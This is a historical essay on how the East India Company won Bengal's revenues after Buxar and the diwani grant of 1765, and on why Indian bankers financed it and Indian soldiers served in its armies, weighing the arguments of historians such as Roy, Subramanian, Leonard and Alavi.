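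Vansittart was defending himself, and two of his colleagues had accused him of making a private deal with the nawab to benefit his own trade. But the council's treaty with the next nawab supports his account of the quarrel. It cancelled the general exemption and left the English paying duty only on salt, at 2.5 per cent. The council was defending an advantage over Indian merchants from which many of its members personally profited.

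In June 1763 Ellis seized Patna. Mir Qasim's troops took it back, and some of his men killed Peter Amyatt, a council member returning from negotiations at Munger. The council declared war and brought Mir Jafar out of retirement. Major Thomas Adams, with at most about 5,000 men, mostly sepoys, beat Mir Qasim's reformed army in a series of battles. Mir Qasim killed his English prisoners and the Jagat Seths, and fled to Awadh. He died poor and forgotten in 1777.

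### Buxar and the end of the nawab's army

Mir Jafar had to concede more for his second reign than for his first. In July 1763 he confirmed the grant of the three districts and promised the Company 30 lakh rupees for the war and its lost trade. He also promised to repay whatever losses private traders could prove to the council. He could keep no more than 12,000 cavalry and 12,000 infantry without the council's consent. In return the council signed a list of his own requests, including one for troops on demand, free of charge. Fourteen months later he agreed to pay 5 lakh a month for the army while a new war lasted. This came to 60 lakh a year, about a quarter of the revenue of the three provinces.

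The new war was with Shuja ud-Daula, the nawab of Awadh and the emperor's vizier, or chief minister. He had taken in Mir Qasim and invaded Bihar, with Shah Alam, now emperor, on his side. Roy finds that Shuja paid his European officers 300 to 1,000 rupees a month. Major Hector Munro put down a mutiny among his sepoys, then met the allies at Buxar in October 1764. He had about 7,000 men, most of them Indian, against perhaps 40,000. The Company won by hard fighting, whereas its victory at Plassey had depended on Mir Jafar keeping his division out of the battle.

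Mir Jafar died early in 1765. In February his son Najm ud-Daula signed a treaty that handed the defence of the provinces to the Company. The council argued that its troops were more dependable than any he could hire and would cost him less. He agreed to keep only the soldiers he needed for ceremony and tax collection, and to accept a deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan, whom he could not dismiss without the council's consent. The nawab still owned most of Bengal's revenue but no longer had an army to protect it.

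### The grant of the diwani

Mughal government had divided a province between two officials. The nazim commanded the troops and punished crime, while the diwan collected the taxes. On 12 August 1765 Shah Alam made the Company diwan of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa for ever. The main terms, which Aitchison prints along with the related agreements, were these:

- The emperor would receive 26 lakh rupees a year (about £325,000), in monthly payments from the Company's factory at Patna. The Company could deduct from this if an enemy invaded the provinces.
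- The nawab would receive about 54 lakh a year, a third of it for his household and the rest for guards and attendants.
- The Company would keep whatever remained. The emperor's stated reason was that it had to maintain a large army to protect the provinces.

Shah Alam also received the districts of Kora and Allahabad from Awadh. Shuja ud-Daula got the rest of his lands back for an indemnity of 50 lakh, according to a catalogue entry for the British Library's *Treaty of Allahabad*.

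The emperor had been on the losing side at Buxar and had no means of collecting Bengal's taxes himself, so he gave up little and gained an income. The Company gained a legal title that its neighbours recognised, along with a great deal of money. The two fixed payments came to about £1 million a year. If total revenue was £2.6 million, that left the Company £1.6 million, though Roy elsewhere puts revenue at 15 million rupees around 1770, which would leave about £0.9 million. The Company had to pay for tax collection and the army out of what was left.

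Bérubé (2020), in *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788*, treats the grant as the moment when the Company took on the economic, judicial and military duties of a territorial state. The Company took over slowly, and the nawab's officials ran much of the civil government until it pushed them aside in the 1770s. As it took over, it cut the nawab's allowance from 54 lakh to 16 lakh by 1772.

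### Why the Company's revenue grew while it fought

Other rulers had held rich provinces and lost them. Roy attributes the Company's success to the taxes available to it, its rivals' strategies and the institutions it chose. His argument begins with how states paid their soldiers.

The Company and Indian rulers all spent most of their revenue on war. The army took about 81 per cent in the Company's three presidencies in 1796–97 and about 80 per cent in the Peshwa's territory around 1780. But an Indian ruler who ran short of cash usually paid a commander with land or the right to tax a district, and the commander raised troops from the proceeds. This saved the treasury money at first, but it lost that district's taxes, so the ruler had less to spend on the next war and had to give away more land or tax rights.

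The Marathas relied on conquest to keep this system going. Tribute from the conquered provinces made up for the taxes that the Peshwa had granted to his officers at home. Defeat at Panipat checked the conquests, and the tribute became harder to collect. By the time of the last wars with the Company, Maratha states were raising loans by mortgaging the right to make land grants.

Armies paid in this way were also hard to command. At Panipat, according to a chronicle that Roy quotes, the commanders considered only their own troops. Many of the soldiers were irregulars, who outnumbered the regulars four to one in the Afghan camp. The Marathas came to depend on horsemen called Pindaris, who supplied their own horses and got no compensation if they lost them, so they had good reason to avoid a hard fight. Haidar Ali of Mysore paid his cavalry fixed wages, but when money was tight he paid them for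 fewer days and expected plunder to make up the difference.

The events of 1760 to 1765 fit this account well, with the Company as the commander. Mir Qasim paid it with three districts, and within five years it had the rest. But the Company then kept the right to collect the taxes and paid its soldiers in cash. Roy argues that this was partly because the Company was an outsider. Indian rulers had long shared power with the families and communities that supplied their troops, while the Company had no such obligations and came from a country that was already centralising its finances for war.

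His revenue estimates, in millions of pounds, compare as follows.

| State | 1764–70 | 1792–1800 | 1818 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Company, all territories | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| Bengal, Bihar and Orissa | 2.6 | 5.8 | – |
| The Peshwa | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Mysore | 0.8 | 2.8 in 1792; 0.4 in 1799 | – |

The Company used its revenue to fund an army, which then won it more revenue. In 1760 the taxes of three districts were meant to support about 10,500 men. The Company's victories over the next four years won it the rest of Bengal's taxes and the indemnity from Awadh. Awadh then became an ally, and between 1786 and 1792 it gave the Company about three-quarters of its revenue in return for protection. The Company had around 70,000 troops towards the end of the century and 153,000 in 1808. It used them to take land from Mysore and the Marathas, which brought in more taxes.

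Tribute from allies was a small part of this income. In 1795 the Company raised at least two-thirds of its revenue in its own territory, while the Peshwa got half or less of his revenue from land tax. But taxes did not cover the full cost of the Company's wars, so it borrowed the rest, mostly in India.

The process was also slow to start. After 1765 the Company spent up to a third of Bengal's revenue on goods for export, so it didn't have to ship silver from London. The famine of 1770, which may have killed 14 million people, wiped out some of the early revenue gains. By 1776 rising costs, especially for the army, had used up the surplus, and the Company was buying its exports on credit again.

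Roy's claim that the Company alone raised its revenue while fighting is too strong. Mysore's revenue more than tripled between 1770 and 1792, then fell because a coalition of three powers took its territory. Roy answers that Mysore's growth depended too much on conquest, but after 1790 the Company's did too. By these estimates, the Peshwa's revenue held up until 1800 and collapsed only once the Company was taking Maratha land. Giving away tax rights explains the loss of Bengal better than it does these later defeats, though it probably made the Marathas less able to recover from theirs.

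### Rich land

Roy thinks land on the Ganges plain could yield perhaps four times as much as land in the dry interior. The Company also had the ports, a near monopoly of saltpetre for gunpowder, and rice it could ship to its troops. A compact, fertile territory cost less to govern per rupee of revenue because it needed fewer officials and police.

His revenue figures for 1853 show a similar gap. The Bengal presidency raised £72 per square mile, while Hyderabad, on the Deccan plateau, raised £19. But these figures reflect both the quality of the land and how effectively taxes were collected. Awadh, a fertile region still under an Indian ruler, raised £48 per square mile, about two and a half times as much as Hyderabad. Among the Company's own territories, Bengal raised about twice as much as Bombay. Good land may therefore account for a twofold or threefold advantage, and the Company's stricter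 tax collection for much of the rest.

Roy says that if rich land had been enough, the nawabs of Bengal would have dominated India before the Company did. Mir Qasim tried to build up his power with new taxes and new infantry, but he ruled for only three years, and the Company was already using the revenue from three of his districts to pay its own troops.

### The bargain with the landholders

The Company still had to collect the taxes from the zamindars, who knew what their land could pay and had no reason to tell the Company. In 1772 it began auctioning the right to collect the taxes, hoping to learn the land's value from the bids. The winners were often wealthy outsiders. They quarrelled with the zamindars, who still had power over the tenants, and some peasants played the two sides against each other. Revenue varied unpredictably from year to year.

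Warren Hastings, the governor-general, wanted better information before making any permanent arrangement. He assigned two junior employees and a few Indian assistants to collect it, in a region of about 40 million people. Philip Francis, his opponent on the council, wanted to leave the estates with the hereditary zamindars and fix a moderate tax for good. Lord Cornwallis, a later governor-general, made a deal with the zamindars in a 1793 law known as the Permanent Settlement.

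The law made each zamindar the owner of his estate. He could sell it, mortgage it or leave it to his heirs, and the Company's new courts would uphold his title. The law also fixed his tax in money permanently, but set it above past collections and beyond what most zamindars could afford. If he failed to pay, the government sold the estate to the highest bidder. Earlier rulers had sent armed men to frighten defaulters, but seldom took their land unless they were disloyal.

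Roy finds it puzzling that the zamindars accepted these terms without protest. He suggests that they were too varied to resist together, and that after decades of arbitrary demands they valued a title that a court would defend. They could also keep the income from any waste land they brought under cultivation. Bankers and officials gained too, since they could now buy land.

Many of the old holders soon lost their estates in a rush of auctions that broke up large properties. Within a few years, the armed nobility had disappeared from the landholding class. The new owners had bought their titles under the Company's law and relied on its courts to keep them. Roy is right that saleable property made landholders comply, but this was partly because buyers replaced those who could not pay.

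The settlement also came too late to explain most of the rise in Bengal's revenue, which had already reached £5.8 million by about 1795. Roy himself attributes the increase to taking more from the landlords, since the land was not producing more, and much of this happened before 1793. The settlement did more to make the revenue dependable than to increase it, and Bengal ran a surplus every year from 1793 to 1837. But it also prevented the government from raising the tax when farm prices began to rise in the 1860s.

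## Why did Indian bankers lend to the Company and move its money?

The Company collected most of its taxes in Bengal, but it also fought in western India, where its Bombay presidency had little trade or land of its own and depended largely on money from Calcutta. The land tax also came in seasonally, while the army needed cash every pay day. Indian bankers could help with both problems by moving money with a hundi and lending until the taxes arrived.

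The nawabs of Bengal had relied on the Jagat Seths in this way. *The 'Great Firm' Theory of the Decline of the Mughal Empire* (Leonard, 1979) finds that rulers throughout India appointed banking houses as their treasurers. *Banias and the British* (Subramanian, 1987) notes that Muslim generals customarily took bankers on campaign to arrange rations and pay.

### What the bankers wanted

Bankers wanted repayment with interest, a profit on the exchange, and a part in handling taxes. By 1750, according to Leonard, they controlled access to tax collection in much of India. They lent tax contractors the money to win their contracts, and sent agents to collect from land they held as security. In Bengal they paid the Company on behalf of landholders, delivering the money in sealed bags. They refused to let anyone open the bags because they thought an inspection would damage their credit.

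Tax money was useful even to a banker who held it only briefly. Leonard describes a custom of uncertain age near Madras, in which a local official collected taxes on the first of the month and lent them to a banker at interest until the twenty-eighth. In the Northern Circars, the coastal districts north of Madras, bankers recovered their loans to the zamindars before the Company received its current taxes. When Company inquiries threatened this arrangement in the 1780s, the main bankers met and refused to stand surety for the zamindars.

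Rich men also needed protection from rulers who were short of money. Sheth (2024) describes how Khushalchand, a banker in Ahmedabad in the 1720s, spent a night in the governor's fort and went home after paying 100,000 rupees. Khushalchand also lent to a rival governor. Lending to both sides was sensible when a banker could not tell which governor would be in power the next year.

### How a war payment travelled

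Suppose the Company's government in Calcutta owes 1 lakh (100,000) rupees to troops camped a few days' march from the Gujarati port of Surat. The sum is invented, but the route and delays come from Company records of the 1780s and 1790s.

1. The Company's Resident, or political agent, at Benares on the Ganges takes 1 lakh of tax silver to a banker with an agent in Surat. Manohardas Dwarkadas had such a business. The banker takes the silver, charges for the exchange and writes a hundi on his Surat agent.
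2. The Resident sends the hundi some 1,100 kilometres to the Company's council at Surat. One of his letters took 22 days in April 1788. Another took 48 days in June and July 1789, when the monsoon would have slowed the messengers.
3. The council presents the hundi and the agent pays in coin. In 1795 Manohardas's agent told the English chief that his cash came from the deposits of the city's small and middling shroffs, so the soldiers' pay would come partly from money changers who had no dealings with the Company.
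4. The council sends the coin to the army under guard, or buys a second hundi on a town nearer the camp.
5. The banker now has 1 lakh too much in Benares and 1 lakh too little in Surat. Merchants in Surat who owe money for Bengal silk give his agent coin and take hundis payable in the east, which refills the Surat chest.

When a banker moves the Company's money, the Company pays first and has to trust him. With a war loan, the banker takes the risk. The Surat banker hands over his coin at once and accepts a bill on the Calcutta treasury, so he has to believe that Calcutta will still have money when the bill falls due. Only the loan shows that a banker was risking his own money on the Company's ability to pay, though historians often discuss both services together as "credit".

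Subramanian explains in her essay for CAPASIA that the cotton and silk trade between Bengal and Bombay was the main channel for the bankers' money, so any disruption to it changed the exchange rate. War also made coin scarce. Bankers settled debts with one another in *aunth*, a form of book credit. An agent of one leading banker testified in 1788 that 100 rupees of aunth normally bought 107 or 108 in coin, but that in wartime it took 103 or 104 of aunth to get 100 in coin. A banker who needed 100,000 rupees in coin would therefore give up about 93,000 in aunth in peacetime and 103,500 in wartime, or 11 per cent more.

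The agent added that shroffs dealt with the Company in ready money, so the Company's costs may not have risen as much. But the bankers bargained hard over the rate, and in 1795 the Calcutta government told the Bombay council to find a way to reduce the bankers' influence on it.

### The bankers of Surat

Subramanian argues that local credit was vital to the Company's expansion in western India. She focuses mainly on the banias, the Hindu and Jain trading and banking communities of Gujarat, and begins with the troubles of Surat.

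In the 1720s the Marathas took over the 28 districts whose taxes supported the city, so its governors turned to the merchants for money. Anand's *Capitalists and Companies* (2020), which draws heavily on Subramanian's later work, recounts that the merchants protested against forced loans five times between 1723 and 1726, with little effect. In 1732 the merchants joined the English in replacing the governor with his nephew, who had himself taken 4 lakh rupees from them.

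Twenty years later the Marathas demanded 2.25 lakh from the city. The merchants asked the head of the English factory to help them find a gentler way of raising the money, because they expected the government's greedy collectors to take 5 or 6 lakh from the inhabitants under a general tax.

The Sidis, seafarers of African descent who commanded the Mughal fleet on this coast, held Surat castle. In 1758 the city's government seized merchants' goods that were ready to ship to Mocha in Yemen, and a man allied to the Sidis killed the nephew of a merchant under English protection. In December Miyan Achhan, the head of a local ruling family, took the city with Maratha help, but the violence continued. By January 1759 most of the merchants openly supported the Company. John Spencer, its chief at Surat, told Bombay that "the whole body of merchants" wanted the English to have the castle.

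Spencer had a reason to exaggerate because he was trying to persuade Bombay to send an expedition, and he had heard the merchants' wishes through a single Indian agent. But the merchants' earlier appeals for help make it plausible that many of them wanted the Company in the castle. A fleet arrived from Bombay in March, and the Company captured the castle. In November the emperor's order confirming the Company's new offices arrived through the banking house of Arjunji Nath Tarvady, which later became the Company's principal banker in Surat.

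Subramanian uses the term "Anglo-Bania order" for the partnership that followed. Banias sent their goods in English ships under English protection and supplied the Company with cloth and credit. The partnership hurt some of the city's Muslim shipowners, who competed with English ships for cargo. In 1763 the Chellabies, one of the leading merchant families, complained to the Ottoman authorities about English interference with their trade.

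In Subramanian's records, Surat's bankers handled much larger sums after the Company gained Bengal's taxes in 1765. In May and June 1761, the Surat council had reported dealings with minor shroffs for between 6,000 and 9,500 rupees each. In November 1767, Calcutta announced that it would send Bombay 5 lakh rupees, and in 1769 Surat received 7 lakh from Bengal.

Bombay then took on a war it could not afford. In 1774 its council offered about 2,500 men to Raghunathrao, a claimant to the office of Peshwa, if he advanced 15 or 20 lakh. The offer led to the first war with the Marathas, which lasted until 1782. The Surat council was still receiving bills of exchange in September 1782, and Calcutta sent it at least three more sets in 1786. By the winter of 1788–89, according to the accountant-general, the government needed 56 lakh to meet its expenses.

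### Torri's objections

The historian Michelguglielmo Torri rejected much of this account in a series of articles. *The Surat Castle Revolutions* (Gommans and Kuiper, 2006) summarises the dispute. Torri denied that the partnership benefited both sides and argued that the banias did not act as a single group. He also thought the Mughal elite kept a great deal of power after 1759 and that the city's factions continually changed allies.

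Subramanian replied in *The Eighteenth-Century Social Order in Surat* (1991) that Torri was confused about who the banias were. She offered new Indian and European documents on their role, and cited Irfan Habib, a leading historian of the Mughal economy, who had identified the banias as the most important trading group of the period. She also described a riot between Parsis and Muslims in 1788, using records she believed Torri did not know about.

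Gommans and Kuiper compared the English version with letters by Dutch East India Company employees in Surat. They found that the letters confirmed much of Torri's detail, but they still sympathised with Subramanian's overall argument. They thought Torri had made too much of a few unwary statements and overrated the Mughal elite's power after 1759. They also pointed out that other forces had captured the castle several times in the previous decade. Nobody in Surat, perhaps not even the English, seems to have thought this capture was a revolution.

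Torri is probably right that the bankers did not act together, and some of the best evidence comes from Subramanian's own essay. In 1795 the English chief at Surat reported that aunth benefited the bankers in the Bengal trade most and oppressed the other shroffs. A petition claimed that more than 5,000 of them had suffered. "Bania" was also a loose term. An ethnographer whom Subramanian cites counted forty subcastes among the banias of Gujarat.

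But this objection weakens the idea of an Anglo-Bania social order more than the argument about war finance. A few houses with agents in Surat, Benares and Calcutta could move the Company's money without the support of every shroff in Surat. These houses could also draw on smaller men's deposits, whether or not those men liked the Company.

The disagreement over who benefited is harder to settle. Anand finds that the Hindu and Jain financiers allied to the Company kept growing richer and set up branches in Bombay, but relies mainly on Subramanian for this. The bankers' own accounts would be better evidence, particularly if they separated profits on Company business from those on cotton and silk.

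### Did bankers bring down the Mughals?

Leonard sees Surat as part of a longer history. She argues that large banking firms were indispensable allies of the Mughal state. Between 1650 and 1750 they moved their credit and trade to regional rulers and European companies, which she considers the decisive factor in the empire's decline.

Her "great firms" were bankers with many branches and a large volume of credit, but she had too little data to set a minimum size. She distinguishes them from village moneylenders, who lent mainly to farmers and did not take deposits or deal in hundis.

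The bankers moved partly because the emperors could no longer protect them. Shivaji's Marathas raided Surat from 1664 onwards, and merchants and bankers left for other cities. The emperors were also becoming worse customers. In 1702 Aurangzeb asked banking firms for interest-free loans to pay overdue wages to his troops in the Deccan, and they refused. Ten years later the future emperor Farrukhsiyar planned to levy money from the rich merchants of Patna, but the governor of Bihar, who had his own dealings with the Europeans, stopped him.

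The bankers had meanwhile found new borrowers. At least eight leading Gujarati firms gave the English at Surat extensive credit between 1634 and 1677. According to Leonard, the Jagat Seths' house lent to the English factory at Patna as early as 1652. In 1714 a firm belonging to the Jagat Seths' relatives agreed to lend to an English trade embassy when other leading bankers in Delhi refused. The family therefore had a long connection with the Company before helping to overthrow Siraj ud-Daula in 1757.

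Other historians have given the bankers a smaller role. Irfan Habib thought they performed limited services, such as testing coin, changing money and issuing hundis. M. N. Pearson described them as largely autonomous and apolitical, though he later modified this view. Leonard replies that a firm that funded official salaries had political importance even if it held no office. Leonard's argument is convincing, but it does not prove that the bankers' withdrawal caused the empire's decline.

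Leonard's article relies on other scholars' published work and has no figures for total credit to the emperors or their rivals. In her example from 1702, a banker could have refused Aurangzeb simply because he was a bad risk, since he already owed his soldiers back pay and was offering no interest. If so, the state was already weak before bankers withheld credit.

The theory also does not explain why the Company won. Many of the bankers who left Surat eventually settled in Poona, where some gained minting rights and became the Peshwa's bankers. The Marathas had raided Surat, but they later benefited from the bankers' arrival. Great firms also served the rulers of Hyderabad, Arcot, Cochin and Travancore. Leonard shows that several successor states could obtain credit, so something other than access to credit must explain the Company's advantage over them.

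### Benares and Wellesley's wars

Benares connected the Company's treasuries in Bengal with western India. Subramanian finds an unprecedented expansion in transfers between the two regions through the city in the late 1780s and 1790s.

One firm, owned by Gujarati Brahmins, had moved from Surat to Murshidabad and then to Calcutta and Benares. By the late eighteenth century it proudly called itself "bankers to the Company", according to Leonard, and lent the Company a lakh of rupees a month on its own. So not all of the Company's bankers were banias by caste.

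This firm's loans of a lakh a month came to 12 lakh rupees a year, about 2 per cent of the Company's annual revenue in the 1790s (about £8 million, or roughly 640 lakh at eight rupees to the pound). The loans may still have mattered a great deal if the cash was available where an army needed it, but financing a large war would have taken many such firms.

Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, fought both Mysore and the Marathas. According to the summary of Subramanian's book *Indigenous capital and imperial expansion* (1996), he could not have realised his imperial vision when and how he did without the banias' timely support. This leaves open whether the Company could have conquered more slowly with less borrowing.

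Her earlier article cites an agreement between the Company and Tarvady Arjunji, found in a military letter from Bombay of February 1806. The letter shows that this banking house had dealings with the army, but it was written after Wellesley had left India. The larger claim would need evidence of enough loans before or during the campaigns of 1803 to affect what the armies could do.

### Was the Company a safer place for money?

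William Dalrymple argues that Indian bankers chose the Company because their capital was safer with it. In a talk reported by Counterview (2019), he said that Hindu bankers in Patna, Benares and Allahabad reduced their dealings with the Marathas and Mughals and sided with the Company, which he called a business decision. The Company offered them bonds with a guaranteed return, which he considered the safest investment available. In Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj*, he also attributes the Company's victory partly to disunity among Indian states and the British Parliament's support.

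A commercial motive for the bankers' support is more convincing than a religious one. Leonard criticises the historian K. M. Panikkar for claiming that Indian merchants worked with Europeans out of an inherited hatred of Muslim rule. The Marathas were Hindus, so bankers who left them for the Company were not escaping Muslim rule.

The case of Mysore partly supports Dalrymple's argument. Tipu Sultan set up state trading agencies, and exiled independent merchants or regulated them heavily. According to Anand, the merchants lost confidence that the state would protect their property and took their business elsewhere. She thinks the Company attracted merchants because it was a merchant too, so wars that interrupted their trade also interrupted its own.

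However, a ruler who trades can compete with merchants. Tipu's state agencies took business from Mysore's merchants, and the Company's employees in Bengal had gone to war in 1763 over their tax advantages over Indian traders. Bankers had more in common with the Company than textile or salt merchants did, because they could profit from its business without competing for the same goods.

The Company also took less care to see bankers repaid when someone else owed them money. Leonard reports that when the Company took over from Indian princes or made settlements with them, it did not enforce payment of their debts to bankers, citing examples from Benares in 1773, Awadh in 1798 and Arcot in 1805. A banker who saw this had good reason to prefer a Company bond to a prince's promise. But Company bonds were safer partly because the Company had the power to decide which debts would be paid.

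### Did the bankers follow success?

Roy doubts that the bankers' support explains much of the Company's rise. He argues that Indian rulers depended on private finance as heavily as the Company did, and that the Company and Indian merchants often distrusted one another. He thinks successful governments attracted bankers, so support from bankers is poor evidence of what made them successful. He also says nobody has shown precisely how a rich private sector affected the result of a battle.

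The sums at Surat fit his argument, because they became large only after the Company had secured Bengal's taxes. By the 1790s the Company's revenue was about twice the Peshwa's, and Roy adds that it had a favourable ratio of debt to income. A banker could therefore prefer the Company without any special attachment to the British.

Surat in 1759 is harder for Roy to explain. The merchants declared for the Company before it had captured the castle, when Bombay's imports averaged only about 15 lakh rupees. But the Company was already strong at sea. In 1756 it had joined the Marathas in capturing Gheria, the base of Tulaji Angre, who had challenged both of them on the coast. It had also won at Plassey. The merchants were therefore choosing a protector that had already won elsewhere, though not yet in Surat.

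Bankers did not abandon the Company every time it lost. A Company force capitulated to the Marathas at Wadgaon in 1779, yet the Surat council was still receiving bills of exchange more than three years later. The Company's government in Calcutta still had Bengal's taxes, which probably mattered more to bankers than one defeat in the west. Roy's argument works best if "success" means a government's ability to repay, which it could keep even after losing a campaign.

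Credit could still affect the war, because tax silver in Calcutta could not pay an army in Gujarat, and taxes due after the harvest could not buy its food in the spring. Bankers would deal with the Company on a large scale because of its revenue, and their networks helped it spend that revenue in time. Other rulers could use the same networks, so the Company's advantage probably came from how much it could send and borrow, and on what terms.

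The most useful record for measuring that advantage would be a dated list of loans to the Company and to the Marathas, with the lenders, interest rates and security. If bankers in the same city charged the Company lower interest than they charged a Maratha ruler before the campaigns of 1803, this would support Dalrymple's claim about safety. If they lent heavily to the Company only after it took Delhi that year, Roy's explanation would look stronger.

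The list would have to separate loans from transfers of the Company's own money, and Indian lenders from British private traders, who were becoming more important in India's financial markets from the 1770s. Comparing each loan with the army's spending that month would be more informative than comparing it with a year's revenue, because even a small loan could prevent a mutiny if the pay chest was empty.

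Refusals would be especially useful evidence. Bankers did sometimes refuse, as when they turned down Aurangzeb in 1702 and would not stand surety for zamindars near Madras in the 1780s. A Company army that had to halt because bankers would not cash its bills, even though Calcutta had the revenue to repay them, would show that credit had an effect of its own. If the army found another lender and marched on, it would be hard to argue that any particular group of bankers had decided the war.

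## Why did Indian soldiers serve the Company?

Indian soldiers were used to choosing their employers, and from the 1750s more and more of them chose the Company. Its wages were not much higher than its rivals', but it paid more regularly, and it gradually added pensions, land and help for soldiers' families. A village boy who enlisted at seventeen could expect an income when he went home at forty.

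### The first battalions

Until the 1740s the Company's settlements relied on small European garrisons and on Indian guards who brought their own weapons. The French were already drilling Indian infantry in the European manner when war reached Madras in 1746. According to *“True to Their Salt”* (Johnson, 2013), historians generally accept that the British learned the method from the French. The Company hired Indian foot soldiers in large numbers at Madras, and during the 1750s it formed them into permanent battalions with uniforms, drill and British officers.

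The Company could not have found enough men in Europe. The British army wanted the same recruits, and Parliament limited the Company's recruiting at home. Recruiters had forced some of the Europeans who did reach India to enlist, a practice known as "crimping".

When Siraj ud-Daula attacked Calcutta in 1756, its governor could gather only about 500 men and half as many muskets, which were rusty. A year later Clive had 3,000 trained soldiers at Plassey. Welsch (2010), in *Forging the Conqueror's Sword*, attributes the difference to the experience Madras had recently gained in many small wars between southern rulers, while Calcutta had concentrated on trade. Clive brought the southern methods to Bengal and in 1757 raised a battalion there, the Lal Paltan, or red battalion.

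Historians disagree about how much the early sepoys contributed. Philip Mason thought the British gained the means to conquer India once they learned the sepoy's value. Channa Wickremesekera replied that British officers despised their Indian troops and mostly used them to guard forts and baggage, while Europeans led the assaults. Johnson, who describes both views, thinks the British were more practical than this. They badly needed trained men in the 1750s and borrowed local practices to get them. Wickremesekera's account fits the fighting against the French better than the fighting in Bengal, where sepoys made up about two-thirds of Clive's army at Plassey and suffered most of its casualties.

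For the early years, the clearest figures are for single armies.

| Year | Force | Total | Europeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1756 | Defenders of Calcutta | about 500 | – |
| 1757 | Clive's army at Plassey | about 3,000 | about 900, or 30 per cent |
| 1760 | Force that Mir Qasim expected in return for Burdwan's taxes | 10,500 | 2,500, or 24 per cent |
| 1764 | Munro's army at Buxar | about 7,000 | about 860, or 12 per cent |
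| 1790s | All three presidencies | about 70,000 | – |
| 1805 | All three presidencies | more than 150,000 | officers 1 to 2 per cent, plus European private soldiers |

### Who enlisted, and who commanded them

The Madras army enlisted Muslims and Hindus of many castes from the Tamil and Telugu country. The Bombay army recruited from the western coast and the Deccan, and its men included low-caste Mahars and members of the Bene Israel, an Indian Jewish community. Most of the Bengal army's men came from villages further up the Ganges, in Bihar, Benares and Awadh, and few were Bengalis.

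Alavi (1993), in *The Company Army and Rural Society*, records that the Company opened permanent recruiting centres in this region in 1779, including at Patna, Buxar, Jaunpur and Ghazipur. But villagers did much of the recruiting themselves. A 1773 report described young men presenting themselves daily on the parade ground. Officers encouraged their sepoys to bring friends and relatives, and when a regiment needed men quickly, it sent trusted Indian officers to find them. Kolff describes the Company's army as a kind of military wing of the region's farming economy, because it sent steady cash to the villages.

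This method of recruiting changed who could join. Low-caste men had been prominent among north Indian soldiers for centuries, and some, such as the Pasis, had fought in Clive's battles. Brahmins and Rajputs from landholding families gradually pushed them out of the Bengal regiments. The Madras army also came to exclude untouchables.

Alavi and Kolff disagree about why the Company's army was high-caste. Alavi emphasises the policy of Warren Hastings and his subordinates, who deliberately promoted high-caste customs in the ranks. Kolff thinks the landholding families made the army high-caste by filling each vacancy with their own relations, as they had already done in the maharaja of Benares's army. In his view the Company could not have stopped them, and its officers later persuaded themselves that the preference for high-caste men had been their own. Kolff's explanation fits better with how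 recruits arrived, since an officer who accepted the men his sepoys brought him had little control over their caste. The policies Alavi describes probably mattered more for keeping these men than for recruiting them.

In some areas the Company wanted soldiers who were not high-caste. Around Bhagalpur, on the edge of the Bihar hills, it raised a Hill Corps from the local clans and used it against those same clans. In 1783 the district's chief official sent four companies under Jaurah, their Indian commandant, to arrest hill chiefs accused of plundering villages.

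A sepoy battalion had up to about 1,000 men. A British captain commanded it with a few junior European officers and sergeants. Indian officers led the companies. Each company had a subadar at its head and jamadars below him, followed by havildars and naiks, who were equivalent to sergeants and corporals. The Company took these titles from Indian armies but changed the work. The jamadar had been an independent recruiter and now became a salaried junior officer. Roy, citing the military historian G. J. Bryant and others, includes this command structure in the useful knowledge that Europeans brought to Indian warfare.

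One Indian officer, Muhammad Yusuf Khan, rose much higher. He commanded the Company's sepoys in the south during the 1750s and then governed Madurai. In the early 1760s he tried to make himself its independent ruler. The Company and the nawab of Arcot besieged him, and he was hanged in 1764. By the end of the century, even the most senior subadar ranked below any British ensign.

### Pay

Wage comparisons don't suggest that the Company attracted soldiers by paying much more than Indian rulers did. Roy reports that foot soldiers in the Maratha chiefs' household troops earned 8 rupees a month in 1800. For Mysore's infantry, he assumes between 50 and 100 rupees a year, or roughly 4 to 8 a month. A Bengal sepoy's basic pay at the time was about 7 rupees a month. Roy warns that wages were unstable and that skilled men could demand far more just before a battle, so these figures are only a rough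 guide.

The Company had a clearer advantage in paying on time. *Eighteenth-Century Statecraft and State Formation in North India* (Coble 1978) follows the career of Walter Reinhardt, a European known in India as Sumru, who commanded a battalion for Mir Qasim. When the battalion demanded its pay, Mir Qasim had no money and ordered the troops to hand in their weapons. Sumru kept the weapons and took the battalion to the nawab of Awadh. After the defeat at Buxar, the nawab trusted Sumru to protect the women of his household. Sumru surrounded them with his soldiers until they paid what he said the battalion was owed.

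Thirty years later, soldiers of the Maratha chief Appa Khandi Rao refused to obey him until they received their back pay. In 1793 he hired George Thomas, an adventurer, to raise a new battalion, and assigned him the taxes of a district to support it. The district was in revolt and Appa had never managed to subdue it, so Thomas's men had to fight the villagers to collect the taxes that paid their wages.

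The Company paid its sepoys in cash from a treasury that Bengal's taxes kept supplied. Its directors also understood that soldiers give their loyalty to the person they see paying them. In the 1760s the nawab of Arcot agreed to fund several sepoy battalions under the Company's command. *Nawabi Karnatak* (Wibulsilp 2019) quotes the directors' orders of 1766 that a British civilian should pay each man directly and that officers should conceal the nawab's part in it. The sepoys were to carry British colours and wear a different uniform from the nawab's other troops. In 1771 the nawab wanted to send these battalions against the raja of Tanjore, and he protested "Surely they are mine as I pay them" when the governor of Madras refused.

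Besides relying on the Company, the nawab kept twelve battalions of his own in the early 1770s, seven of them with European officers, some borrowed from the Company. Awadh also competed for recruits. After Buxar its nawab, Shuja ud-Daula, turned from Mughal cavalry to peasant infantry, and so wanted the same men as the Bengal army. In 1775 his successor agreed to reduce his regiments and put British officers over those that remained, which left young men from Awadh with one fewer independent army to join.

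### Caste, family and land

High-caste Hindus had strict rules about food, water and travel, and a man who broke them could lose his standing at home. The Company accommodated these rules. Alavi notes that when Hastings had to send Bengal troops to Bombay for the first Maratha war, he marched them across India because he believed a sea voyage would offend their religion. When the Company sent Bengal sepoys to Sumatra by sea in 1789, it asked for volunteers, who supervised the filling of their own water casks and chose their food. Sepoys also lived in their own huts instead of barracks, which made it easier to cook and eat apart.

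Service could raise a family's rank as well as protect it. Sepoys on leave refused to grow potatoes, a crop they associated with lower castes. In Awadh, former soldiers could take complaints to the nawab's government through British officers. By the 1830s the king of Awadh would send an agent with the soldier to hurry the local officials, who sometimes decided wrongly in the soldier's favour to please the agent. This gave soldiers' families a considerable advantage over their neighbours in quarrels over village land.

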